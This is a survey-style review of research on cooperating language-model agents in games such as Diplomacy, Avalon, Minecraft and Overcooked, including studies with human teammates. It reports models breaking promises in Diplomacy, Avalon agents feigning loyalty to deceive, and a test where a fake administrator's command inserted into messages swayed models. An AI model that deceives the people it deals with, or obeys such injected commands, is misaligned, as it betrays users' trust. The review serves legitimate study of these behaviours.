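GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many messages as Gemini 3 Flash but completed fewer tasks. DeepSeek sent the fewest messages and completed the fewest tasks. Shu and colleagues suggest that there is a best amount of talk, enough to coordinate without crowding out useful actions. Four models are too few to establish this, particularly since they differ in general ability. Failure may also cause some of the extra talk, because a team that succeeds can stop early, while a struggling team has many more rounds to send messages.

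The timing of messages may be more informative. DeepSeek agents sent their first message in round 5 on average, while the other models started in round 1 or 2. By then, a specialist may have walked in the wrong direction or used up materials a teammate needed.

Shu and colleagues also sorted 61 faulty messages from Gemini's games by type of error. Of these, 23 (38%) were outdated or redundant, the largest group. In one, an agent asked whether the sticks were ready after the wizard had already made the staff. Another ten confused the agents' roles, for example by asking the wrong teammate for coal, and nine contained factual errors such as the wrong name for an item. Gemini's teams sent 11 messages per task, or about 1,100 over the 100 tasks, so outdated or redundant messages were probably a small fraction of the total.

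### Comparing the team with other arrangements

To find out what teamwork contributes, Shu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash under several other conditions and compared the results with its 52% completion rate on all 100 tasks. The other conditions probably used only 35 tasks. Their results include 5.7%, 22.9% and 28.6%, which are impossible with one attempt at each of 100 tasks but correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 35, and the paper uses a 35-task subset elsewhere. The ordinary team completed 54.3% of that subset. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

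| Condition | Success | Likely count |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% | 2 of 35 |
| Plan written by people, no messages | 17.6% | 6 of 34 |
| No messages | 22.9% | 8 of 35 |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% | 10 of 35 |
| Ordinary team | 54.3% | 19 of 35 |
| Team with a coordinator who reads every message | 60.0% | 21 of 35, or 60 of 100 |

The correction makes little difference to the main result. Without messages, the team loses 11 of its 19 successes, too many to be explained by chance. As in ALEM, players with separate knowledge or skills do much worse if they cannot talk.

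The paper also concludes that a plan written by people makes silent teams slightly worse, because they cannot repair it when something goes wrong, and that a coordinator that reads every message improves on ordinary chat. Both conclusions are plausible, but each rests on a difference of about two tasks, which could easily be luck.

The single agent completed about half as many tasks as the team. It doesn't have to explain anything to a partner, but it makes only one move per round, while a team of ten makes ten. It may have failed for lack of time unless the researchers gave it more rounds, and its average of 28 rounds suggests they didn't. This result confirms that the tasks are too big for one agent, but it doesn't measure how well the team coordinates.

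Many of the tasks are also shorter than their time limits suggest. When Shu and colleagues cut the limit from 50 rounds to 10, the team still completed 13 of the 35 tasks in the subset (37.1%), roughly two-thirds as many as with the full limit. Withholding the guides to recipes and locations hurt more, reducing success to 29.4%.

### When talking uses up the clock

Both ALEM and AgentWorld pause while their players write, so the players lose little by sending a message. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026), earlier called EmCoop, limits real time as well as game steps. Its agents gather resources and make tools in a world based on Crafter, a single-player survival game. More valuable resources require better tools and more players. In one condition the agents work without messages, in another a leader directs the rest, and in a third they speak in turn before anyone acts. Every average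 below comes from five games.

| Average score | No messages | With a leader | Speaking in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5.4 agents | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| Six GPT-5.4 agents | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| Six GPT-5.4-mini agents | 87 | 142 | 27 |
| Six Llama 4 Scout agents | 33 | 51 | 20 |

Silent teams of three GPT-5.4 agents completed about 100 game steps before time ran out, compared with 68 with a leader and 54 when they spoke in turn. The lost steps matter because teams can collect the valuable resources only late in the game, after making the necessary tools. Yang and colleagues add that GPT-5.4's separate plans were already good enough that discussion helped little.

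A leader seemed to help larger teams of weaker models. The improvement is fairly convincing for Llama 4 Scout, whose scores varied little from game to game, but it could be chance for GPT-5.4-mini, whose scores with a leader had a standard deviation of 89. Teams of only three GPT-5.4-mini agents scored far lower on average with a leader than without messages. Weak models acting as leaders often assigned jobs that the workers did not yet have the tools to do.

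These results are compatible with ALEM, where messages were essential and the game paused for them. When the game doesn't pause, a useful compromise might be to talk only when a plan is likely to fail. Yang and colleagues tried this with software that checks the agents' plans and starts a discussion if, for instance, too few players are heading for a target. In one game with three GPT-5.4-mini agents, such a discussion led the team to switch from collecting wood to making tools, and the team later reached stone and coal.

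### Getting lost on a large map

A team can also fail because its members cannot find their way. In *When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability* (Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe, 2026), three agents must find and defuse five bombs in a building. An agent that finds a bomb but lacks the right tool has to call a teammate to the room. The experiments make the building larger but keep the task the same. On every turn, each agent receives the complete map as text, without the bomb locations.

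Teams of o4-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, scored the full 90 points in buildings with 5, 8 and 16 rooms. They averaged 83 points with 53 rooms and 20 with 100. Even in the largest building, 90% of their actions were valid, so they could still follow the rules. Gama and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the difficulty of planning routes from a long written map.

That explanation is likely but incomplete. Some teams may have run out of time, because every team had 100 rounds whatever the size of the building, and the 53-room games already took 79 on average. A basic search program run on the same maps would show how many bombs three players can reach in 100 rounds. The averages also come from only three games per building. Still, the perfect scores in small buildings show that these agents could share tools and call for help, so a failure in a large world does not by itself show that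 they can no longer cooperate.

### When a team does more harm than good

*CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) simulates forest fires with crews of firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters. Fighting a fire badly can be worse than leaving it alone, whereas an incompetent team in ALEM or AgentWorld just earns few points. The paper compares four published ways of organising a team, some with a leader and some without, all running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

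The teams did well when the work was easy to divide. The best method cut an average of 72 out of 75 marked trees. But no team rescued anyone when the task was to find civilians at unknown locations and bring them to safety.

In the firefighting levels, a team loses one point for each tree destroyed and 20 for each agent lost. Doing nothing about a known fire lost 520 points on average, while sending eight firefighters to put it out lost between 593 and 636, depending on the method. The difference equals the penalty for losing about four to six firefighters. Teams also scored worse than doing nothing when they tried to contain a fire without water. In two levels where they first had to find the fire, they scored the same as doing nothing, so they apparently had no effect.

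Leaders sent several agents to cut the same tree, and agents in teams without a leader repeated vague instructions to each other. The agents were especially poor at changing a plan. When the fire crossed the line where a crew had meant to stop it, most agents carried on with the old plan, and many died as a result.

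## Team games with opponents: agreeing tactics and judging whom to trust

Unlike a forest fire, an opponent can watch a team and act against its plan, so a division of labour that won one game may lose the next. Opponents also make messages less reliable, because a player may gain by misleading the others. In some games, players don't know who is on their side.

### Two against two in Minecraft

*PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes two *Minecraft* contests between teams of two. Each game runs in real time for two minutes. In Mushroom War, the teams harvest mushrooms, which regrow only if the players keep clearing slime blocks from their area. Opponents can destroy the mushrooms or add slime. In Dash & Dine, the teams grow and cook food, but each team can score with only three kinds of food. Opponents can dig up a crop that a recipe needs, so a team has to consider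 what its opponents might do when choosing recipes.

The researchers' own agent system, TactiCrafter, gives both players a shared plan of at most six lines in ordinary language, listing who does what. Each player's model turns its part into code. After the game, one module updates a list of what each action requires and produces, and another uses the opponents' chat to guess their tactics. The system uses both results in the next plan. Opponents' tactics are easier to guess here than in most games because the software posts many of the players' actions in a chat that both teams can read.

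Running on GPT-4o, TactiCrafter won 46% of its games against scripted teams, counting a draw as half a win. A simpler system that writes both players' code with a single prompt before the game won 42%. A full run is 150 games, so the difference could easily be chance. One of the five scripted opponents in each contest does nothing. If TactiCrafter always beat that one, it won about a third of its other games. Removing the module that analyzes opponents lowered the win rate by one point, to 45%.

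There is better evidence that the system learns an opponent's habits. After five games against one scripted team, TactiCrafter played a sixth against either the same team or a different one. On average, it scored 1.5 points more than familiar teams and 2.8 points fewer than unfamiliar ones. It won 47% of its games against familiar teams and 38% against unfamiliar ones, though the first figure comes from only about 30 games.

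Practising against a copy of itself helped TactiCrafter in one contest and hurt it in the other. In Mushroom War, its average margin against the scripted teams improved from −8 points to −1.8 after 15 practice games. In Dash & Dine, where the opponents' choices matter more, its margin fell from +3 to −5.2 after 20 games. Schipper and colleagues conclude that the system had fitted its tactics to its copy. Hanabi agents trained through self-play likewise do worse with new partners.

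In one practice game in Dash & Dine, a reasonable plan failed when a player on the blue team looked for sweet berries in its own inventory instead of in the field, decided there were none and dug up potatoes without replanting them. The team lost by 26 points. Both teams had also told their players to wait for signals from each other, which wasted much of the two-minute game. By the 17th game, both teams had dropped the signals.

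### Talking before each turn in Pokémon

Players can talk without losing time when the game waits for them. *Multi-agent LLM coordination in a Pokémon 2v2 environment* (Grabner, 2026) uses such a game to compare different amounts of talk. Two copies of Qwen3.8-27B each control one Pokémon and fight two opponents whose full abilities they can't see. The opponents follow a script that always picks the most damaging attack. Every condition uses the same set of battles.

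| Condition | Battles won | Prompt tokens per battle |
|---|---|---|
| Free talk until both have chosen | 64% | 978,000 |
| One model controls both Pokémon | 54% | 450,000 |
| One message each | 52% | 654,000 |
| No talk | 42% | 259,000 |

In one opening turn, the first player planned to burn one opponent and asked its partner to make the other opponent lose a turn. The partner corrected the player's mistake about which attacks would be weak against these opponents, then agreed to the plan. Players can therefore use conversation to catch errors as well as to divide targets.

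Grabner suggests that the conversation itself causes the gain, because two talking agents beat one model that plans both moves. The numbers are too small to establish this. All the published win rates are even percentages, as they would be after 50 battles each. If so, the agents that talked freely would have won only five more battles than the single model. They would have won 11 more than the silent agents, which is harder to attribute to chance. But players also learn which move their partner has chosen, and Grabner has not yet separated the effect of knowing the move from the effect of talking. The test also covers only one model, and its scripted opponents never bluff or change their approach.

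### How CICERO tied its messages to its plans

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who holds 18 wins. Before each turn, the players negotiate in private, and then everyone reveals their orders at once. One player's army can support another's attack, so players need allies to advance. But promises aren't binding, and only one player can win outright.

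Meta's CICERO, built in 2022, was the first program to play Diplomacy at a strong human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe its two parts in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. A planner chooses moves, and a small language model, trained on messages from human games, writes messages that fit them. For each message, the planner gives the model CICERO's intended move and a plausible move for the recipient that would suit CICERO. Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much. Experts judged 93% of the unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% from a version that did not receive the planned moves.

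The planner also has to decide how far to believe what others say. It assumes that each player *i* picks a strategy πᵢ that maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ‖τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected result when the others follow π₋ᵢ, and τᵢ estimates, from human games, what a person would do after the same conversation. D measures how far πᵢ departs from τᵢ, and λ sets the penalty for departing. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the solution gives each move *a* a probability proportional to τᵢ(a) × exp(uᵢ(a)/λ).

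In an invented example, England has promised to withdraw. People who make such a promise withdraw 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and attacking is worth one unit more to England than withdrawing. With λ = 1, the weight of an attack is 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 against 0.8 for withdrawing, so the planner assigns an attack a probability of 40%. With λ = 0.5, that probability rises to 65%. The planner treats the promise as evidence, but gives it less weight when England would gain by breaking it.

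CICERO recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so a statement that was honest when sent can become false before the turn ends. The planner also accounts only for how messages affect the current turn, not for how a broken promise might affect a relationship later.

In 40 games of an online league, CICERO averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. The opponents did not know they were playing against a program.

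### Whether CICERO won by cooperating

A player can win at Diplomacy by being persuasive or by choosing better moves. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two skills in 24 games, each with two to four people and CICERO in the remaining seats. This time the people knew that some players were programs. CICERO won 20 games. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if it were no better than the people.

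To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's intended moves before discussion began. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that the recipient had not originally planned.

| Sender | Recipient | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
| CICERO | Person | 10.9% |
| Person | CICERO | 8.6% |
| CICERO | CICERO | 7.0% |

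People were about twice as good as CICERO at persuading other people. Prejudice against programs may explain some of that difference, since by the end of a game the players could usually tell which opponents were CICERO. They suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. But an automatic check found that CICERO broke commitments to people in 0.76% of its messages, while people broke commitments to each other in 1.5% of theirs. The check is crude, and only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, but its results don't support the players' belief that CICERO was less honest than people.

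People also lied more often to CICERO than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that 3.7% of human messages contained deliberate lies to CICERO and 0.6% contained lies to other people. These figures exaggerate the difference because most human messages went to CICERO. People lied in about 5% of the messages they sent to CICERO and about 2% of those they sent to other people.

In a separate set of 180 games, CICERO played only against itself, with three of the seven copies able to send messages. Copies whose messages could discuss only game moves finished with 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO relies on its strategy, not its messages. The evidence for this is good, but the 180 games show only that CICERO's messages have little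 effect on other copies of CICERO.

A player that persuades poorly can still cooperate, because it can also propose an alliance with a move. Meta trained another program, Diplodocus, to play *Gunboat* Diplomacy, which forbids messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the Diplomacy expert Zijlstra describes how Diplodocus, playing Germany, made a strong case for an alliance by using an opening that committed it entirely to one ally. Zijlstra has adopted a milder version but is uncomfortable committing as fully as Diplodocus did.

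### General language models at the negotiating table

CICERO needed special training, whereas newer language models can play Diplomacy from a written description of the board. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The score adds up the years survived, the supply centres held at the end and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 at 40.6. The lowest score among the 12 models listed was 29.4.

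The researchers also checked whether four models kept their promises, using GPT-4o to find the promises and compare them with the next orders.

| Type of promise | Share broken, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10–30% |
| Not to attack, or to help defend | 19–49% |
| To join an attack | 60–78% |
| To support another player's unit | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that models break the promises that would limit them most, but incompetence could produce much the same pattern. A player can often keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas supporting an ally takes a precise order at the right moment. The models often got such orders wrong, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of all orders in the main test. Either problem leaves the ally without support, but correcting a model's inability to write the order requires a different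 approach from correcting its intent to break a promise.

Friendly relations may also hurt an agent's results. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, a statistically significant lead, but with messages it led by only 0.65. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take land from its allies, because it kept unusually friendly relations with the other players. That is plausible, but with 20 games per condition, the lead with messages is so uncertain that it may not really be smaller than the lead without them.

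Some models are too easy to win over, and a model that obeys any message formatted as an order can't be a dependable ally, however well it otherwise plays. In another experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to change their minds. Mistral-Small, a small open model, played all the other powers. Lying improved a power's attitude in 11% of attempts, and inserting a fake administrator's command into the message did so in 31%.

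In human games, players who negotiate more also tend to do better. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, labelled eight tactics in human messages, including discussing specific moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight correlated weakly with gains in supply centres (0.13 to 0.24), with discussing moves the strongest. Negotiation may not be the cause, because a player who is doing well has more to offer and more people to talk to. When three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters wrote replies in the same situations, they underused reassurance and personal opinions. Training on messages from successful players made the models' style more human, but Li and colleagues did not test whether it made them better at the game.

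Refusing to cooperate can be sensible in a two-player game with one winner, where an alliance can achieve little. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game of this kind, 15 models sent each other many diplomatic offers over 54 matches but agreed to peace only once. Peace meant a draw, and the prompt told the models to seek victory.

### Finding allies when roles are secret

Hidden-role games such as Avalon, Werewolf and *Among Us* conceal whose side each player is on, which Diplomacy players always know. In five-player Avalon, three players are loyal and two are evil. Only the evil players and one loyal player, Merlin, know who is evil. A leader proposes a team for each mission, everyone votes on it, and the members then secretly choose success or failure. Loyal players must choose success, and the mission fails if even one member chooses failure. The loyal side needs three successful missions,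 but it still loses if the evil side can then identify Merlin, so Merlin has to guide the others subtly.

*Cooperation on the Fly* (2023) used Avalon to test ad hoc teamwork because loyal players have to work out who their teammates are during the game. The language models of the time forgot early events and invented others. To address this, the paper introduced an agent that retrieves facts from earlier rounds and writes a short program to infer each player's role. A moderator still decided when the agents could speak.

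By 2026, models could keep track of opponents over a series of games. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had five copies of GPT-5.1 play 50 games in a row, with new roles each time. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes about the others, which they could read in later games. Over the last 30 or so games, the two players with the most favourable notes got onto 46% more mission teams than the two with the least favourable.

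Ellawela's result shows that the agents used their notes, or at least had stable preferences, but not that they became better at finding allies. Roles are reassigned in every game, so a player who was loyal last time is no more likely to be loyal now. One agent made this point in game 35, warning that relying on past games was a trap if a trusted player had now drawn an evil role. The notes do describe loyal and evil play differently. In them, the agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was loyal and never after games in which he was evil, but they already knew his role when they wrote this. A better test would compare how often teams with and without memory choose loyal players.

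Evil players can also make the evidence less useful. Suppose Alice and Bob go on the first mission and it succeeds. Charlie, who is loyal but not Merlin, knows that two of the other four players are evil. Of the six possible evil pairs, one leaves both Alice and Bob loyal, four include exactly one of them, and one is Alice and Bob themselves. If each evil player lets an early mission succeed with probability *s*, independently of the other, the chance that both are loyal is

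1 / (1 + 4s + s²)

If evil players always sabotage (s = 0), success proves that both are loyal. With s = 0.36, the chance that both are loyal after a success is 39%. With s = 0.75, it is 22%, barely above the 17% that Charlie started with.

The evil agents used this tactic of letting early missions pass more often when they reasoned for longer. They did so in 9 of 12 games at medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 other five-player games at low effort and none of a further six games at low effort. The difference is probably real, though games in a series are not independent because they share the same memories. Longer reasoning evidently helps a model to look like a good teammate, which makes early cooperation a less reliable sign of loyalty.

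### What a win rate leaves out

A team can win because it cooperates well, because its members are individually strong or because the other side is weak. *DipLLM* (2025) reports that its agent, a language model trained for the version of Diplomacy without messages, won 22.3% of its games. That is well above the one in seven that an average player could expect in a seven-player game. Each game set one agent against six copies of another, and the result doesn't show whether the agent formed alliances or just fought better.

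Some benchmarks try to measure individual skill first. Yao and colleagues test whether a model can play Diplomacy by giving it passive neighbours and no negotiation. In the full game, they score the model's actions separately from the outcome. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BattleAgentBench*, divide a tank battle into seven stages. An agent first drives to a target alone, then works with one partner, and later joins a fixed team or makes temporary alliances with rivals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered 79% of the distance to the target when it drove alone, but none of the seven small open models covered half. A bad result for those models in the alliance stage would therefore be weak evidence about their diplomacy.

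In mixed-motive games too, an overall ranking can hide an agent's weakness in some scenes, because the agent can make up the points in easier ones. In the 2024 Concordia contest, Smith and colleagues found the language-model agents particularly weak in scenes that called for persuasion or enforcing a norm.

Predicting what another player will do is closer to what a teammate needs. In the three cooperative games that Xu and colleagues used, the best predictor, o3, was right 44% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. In the four competitive games it was right 39% of the time, compared with 27% for guessing, and in the video game *Pong* it did worse than chance. In some of the mixed-motive games, open models were generally worse than commercial reasoning models at predicting others but earned about as many points, because they tended to choose actions that benefited both players.

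## Experiments with human teammates

CICERO negotiated with people, but most of the agents described so far had only other programs as partners. A person learns an agent's quirks, keeps moving while it thinks, and may stop cooperating. Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Many test reinforcement-learning agents, which choose moves almost instantly, so their results don't apply directly to language models, which need time to write an answer.

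### Keeping up with a human partner

People playing *Overcooked* make about three moves per second. In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 needed about four seconds to pick its next task after a command and often let the soup burn.

Their solution, which they first released in 2023, has three components. GPT-3.5 interprets what the person says and writes the replies. A smaller model, Llama 2 13B, picks the next task, such as chopping a tomato, and a script works out the individual moves. If the person says "chop 3 tomatoes" and later "one more", the smaller model picks tasks using the person's exact words until GPT-3.5's interpretation arrives, then uses that instead.

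The agent picks the task *a* with the highest value of

log P(a) + αV(a)

Here P(a) is the probability that the small model assigns to task a, and V(a) is a value the researchers set by hand for how much the task helps complete orders. While a request is outstanding, α is small, so the agent mostly does what the person asked. Afterwards α is larger, so the agent gives more weight to completing orders.

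Sixty volunteers tested the design, 15 in each of four kitchens. They practised with three versions of the agent and then played one scored game with each version. In the divided kitchen, neither player can finish an order alone.

| | Time to choose a task | Time to make a move | Average score, four kitchens | Score, divided kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model and script | 4.16 s | 0.61 s | 69 | 33 |
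| Small model and script | 2.30 s | 0.28 s | 81 | 58 |
| Full agent | 1.07 s | 0.08 s | 116 | 100 |

The full agent chose tasks faster than the small model alone because its small model had less to read. People also preferred the full agent, by as much as 50 percentage points over the large-model version in the scored games. That version's low score reflects both its delay and its lack of the hand-set values.

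### One cycle of DPT-Agent

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, went further and used ordinary rules for the fast part of their agent. DPT-Agent is named after dual process theory, which distinguishes quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Its rules form a finite-state machine that always has a next task ready, so the agent never has to wait for the language model. The model runs in the background and sometimes changes the rules.

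Each game step lasts 0.25 seconds. In the following invented example, the model takes three seconds to describe the partner and two seconds to write new instructions:

1. At step 100, 25 seconds into the game, the rules choose to prepare beef for a burger. A path-finding program turns this into moves. Meanwhile, the harness sends the game's history to the language model and asks about the partner's habits.
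2. At step 112, the answer arrives. The partner keeps chopping lettuce and leaves finished burgers on the counter. The agent has had time for 12 moves since the request.
3. The harness now asks whether the rules need changing. It includes this description, the latest events and a list of guidelines that the model has written by reviewing what gained or lost points.
4. At step 120, the model returns a short piece of code, which tells the agent to serve a burger if there is a finished one on the counter.
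5. The rules check that condition before acting. If the partner has already served the burger, the agent ignores the outdated instruction and keeps cooking.

The observation took five seconds, or 20 steps, to affect play, but the agent could use all of those steps. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version in which the harness requested new code every 25 steps and a new description of the partner every 75. A 500-step game therefore allows only six descriptions.

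This design especially helps models that think for a long time. The researchers first tested it with simple partner programs that each did one job, such as preparing beef. With ReAct, a standard method in which a model reasons before it acts, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 7 points at low reasoning effort and −43 at high effort, because the game deducts points for missed orders. With DPT-Agent, o3-mini scored 55 at high effort.

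They then recruited 71 university students and kept the data from 68. Each student played two games with each of four agents, in random order. All four agents ran on GPT-4o mini and had the fast rules. Reflexion is a version of ReAct that also writes down lessons from its mistakes.

| Average score with people | New Counter Circuit (36 people) | New Asymmetric Advantages (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
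| ReAct | 99.0 | 115.0 |
| Reflexion | 97.8 | 119.7 |
| DPT-Agent without partner model | 103.2 | 152.0 |
| DPT-Agent | 111.5 | 160.6 |

DPT-Agent's lead over ReAct is convincing in the second kitchen but not in the first, where it is 12.5 points with a standard error of about 11, assuming the averages are independent.

None of the students played with the rules alone. That comparison would have been valuable because, in a separate test without a partner, the rules beat every language model that chose its own tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DPT-Agent doesn't consistently outperform the rules with every model. The experiment therefore shows that DPT-Agent's way of adding a language model works better than two others, but it doesn't show that adding one makes the rules a better teammate.

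### Whether modelling the partner helps

The partner model, the part of DPT-Agent that describes the other player's habits, added 8 to 9 points in each kitchen. The paper calls this a significant improvement, but the standard errors of the differences are about 9 and 11 points. A comparison within each student's own games might be more precise, but the published table doesn't give one. With the simple programs as partners, the partner model raised scores for 10 of the 17 language models and lowered them for the other seven.

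The 2024 experiment tested the question more directly. Zhang and colleagues recruited 80 people through a university and kept the data from 68. Each person played three burger-making games with each of two agents built on GPT-4o mini, one with a partner model and one without. The researchers didn't tell people how the agents differed, and randomly assigned them to four groups with different rules about messages. People sent messages by clicking buttons such as "We need beef", while the agent could write up to ten words of its own. The table gives the average of each person's best score out of three games.

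| Messages allowed | People | Without partner model | With partner model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Person to agent | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Agent to person | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both ways | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The partner model made no significant difference to the score. People agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when it used the partner model (p < 0.001), but the effect was small, at about a third of a standard deviation. At the end, most people said they noticed a difference between the agents, but they couldn't reliably tell which one understood them better.

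The researchers had earlier tested both agents with a fixed rule-based partner. The agent with the partner-model module averaged 136 points and the one without it averaged 115.5, which they took as proof that the module worked. But with ten games each and standard deviations of 26 and 30, a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in eight. The module may have had little effect on the score even with a predictable partner.

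Messages didn't raise scores either. The group with messages in both directions scored about 15 points less than the silent group, which is the value of one lettuce burger. People said that sending messages got in the way of cooking and that the agent's messages were hard to pay attention to. But most of those who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, so sending them can't explain much of the loss. Watching the message box may have distracted people, or the groups may have differed in skill, since each had fewer than 20 people. Everyone could also see the whole kitchen. In ALEM and AgentWorld, where players know different things and the game pauses for messages, silence did far more harm.

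*DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger benefits from modelling the partner. Its agent uses GPT-4o as the slow part and a Llama model with 13 billion parameters as the fast part. The slow part reasons first about what the partner knows about the game, then about their style (for example, completing whole orders alone or specialising in ingredients), and finally about what they intend to do next.

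In the first test, a person followed a fixed strategy for five games in each of three kitchens. DPMT averaged between 101 and 121 points, the hierarchical language agent between 60 and 99, and DPMT without its partner model between 9 and 44. Then 30 people with their own ways of playing tried all the agents in 90-second games. On a five-point questionnaire about skill, smoothness and understanding, they gave DPMT about 4.0, the hierarchical agent about 3.0 and the version without the partner model about 2.1. DPMT also had the highest game scores.

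The design of both comparisons favours DPMT. DPMT's slow part consists entirely of the partner model, so removing it also leaves a small model to choose every task without GPT-4o's help. A fairer control would keep GPT-4o and have it reason about the orders but not the partner. The hierarchical agent received no commands, although its designers built it largely to follow them.

### When the agent is too fast

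A trained agent can instead act too fast for human partners. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested this with one self-play agent at two speeds. The agent normally made a decision on every frame of *Overcooked*. For the slower version, the researchers drew the time between actions from recordings of human pairs and changed nothing else. After exclusions, 91 people played 20 games each with the fast agent, 85 with the slow one, and 62 pairs played without an agent.

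Surprisingly, people did more of the work than the fast agent at every job, probably because the agent had trained only with partners as fast as itself and was not used to a person who barely moved between its decisions. Roles were clearer with the slow agent, which put relatively more onions in the pot while people did more of the plating.

To compare output, Roessling and colleagues divided the mixed team's deliveries by those of human pairs or agent pairs, whichever delivered more. The ratio rose from 0.13 with the fast agent to 0.75 with the slow one, but this overstates the improvement because slowing the agent also slowed the agent pairs used in the denominator. Even with the agent at human speed, mixed teams delivered fewer soups than human pairs (p = .04). The researchers conclude that matching the speed improved the division of labour but not the team's total output.

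The human pairs may also have been unusually committed. The researchers excluded people who didn't finish or didn't do the necessary cooking, which removed 45% of those recruited for human pairs, compared with 10% and 22% of those who played with an agent. Many of the 45% may have been excluded only because their partner left, since that makes the data from both players unusable.

How much delay people tolerate depends on the task. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that moderate delays in ordinary chat improved people's ratings of a model's answers, and that some users took the wait as a sign of deliberation. People are unlikely to be as forgiving in a cooking game when an agent blocks a passage while it deliberates.

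### The best score and the preferred partner

People don't always prefer the partner they score highest with. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu et al., 2021), participants played with SmartBot, a rule-based program that uses common human conventions, and with an agent trained by other-play. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* notes that learned agents in general had slightly overtaken rule-based ones in Hanabi, yet people still considered the rule-based ones better teammates.

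Predictability may be part of the reason. In the 2024 burger experiment, some people said they understood an agent when it followed a regular pattern, such as always doing one job straight after another. Others looked for a sensible division of labour, such as the agent cooking beef because they were chopping lettuce.

The DPT-Agent experiment found a smaller mismatch between score and preference. Students ranked the four agents, with four points for first place and one for last. In the second kitchen, the version without the partner model averaged 2.97 points for preference and the full agent 2.78, although the full agent had scored slightly higher with the students. The preferred version also did a slightly larger share of the work, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that people like partners who work more. With 32 students, neither the difference in preference nor the difference in score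 is large enough to be sure of.

Asking people whether they enjoyed a game measures cooperation only crudely, so some researchers are developing better questionnaires. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based program and two with a trained agent. Their answers helped test new scales for how cooperative a partner seems.

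### Human proxies

A human proxy, which is a program that imitates people, can play thousands of games at little cost and lets researchers test every agent with the same teammate. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four human proxies for Hanabi, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They started with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website for Hanabi players.

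They first trained a network to predict the human player's next move. Pure imitation breaks down when a game reaches a position that is rare in the records. Copies of the three-player imitators lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 66% to 76% of games. The researchers therefore continued training through self-play, minimising

(1 − λ)L + λD

L is the usual training loss, which falls as the agent scores more, and D measures how far the proxy's choices have moved from the imitator's. A larger λ keeps the proxy closer to human play. CICERO's planner uses a similar penalty.

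After this training, the proxies scored zero in fewer than 1% of games. When they played with copies of themselves, they averaged about 23 points in pairs and 21 in teams of three. In two-player games they still predicted the exact human move 63% of the time, only slightly less often than the imitators. The human move was among their two most likely choices 82% of the time. They also gave hints about as often as people did.

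To test an agent, developers must first register the experiment. They then get a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server. Developers may train on only 3,079 of the human games. The table shows average scores with the proxies.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 |
| Off-belief learning, trained without human games | 21.04 | not tested |
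| Agent trained with an imitator of the released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek R1, not told | 5.43 | 14.38 |

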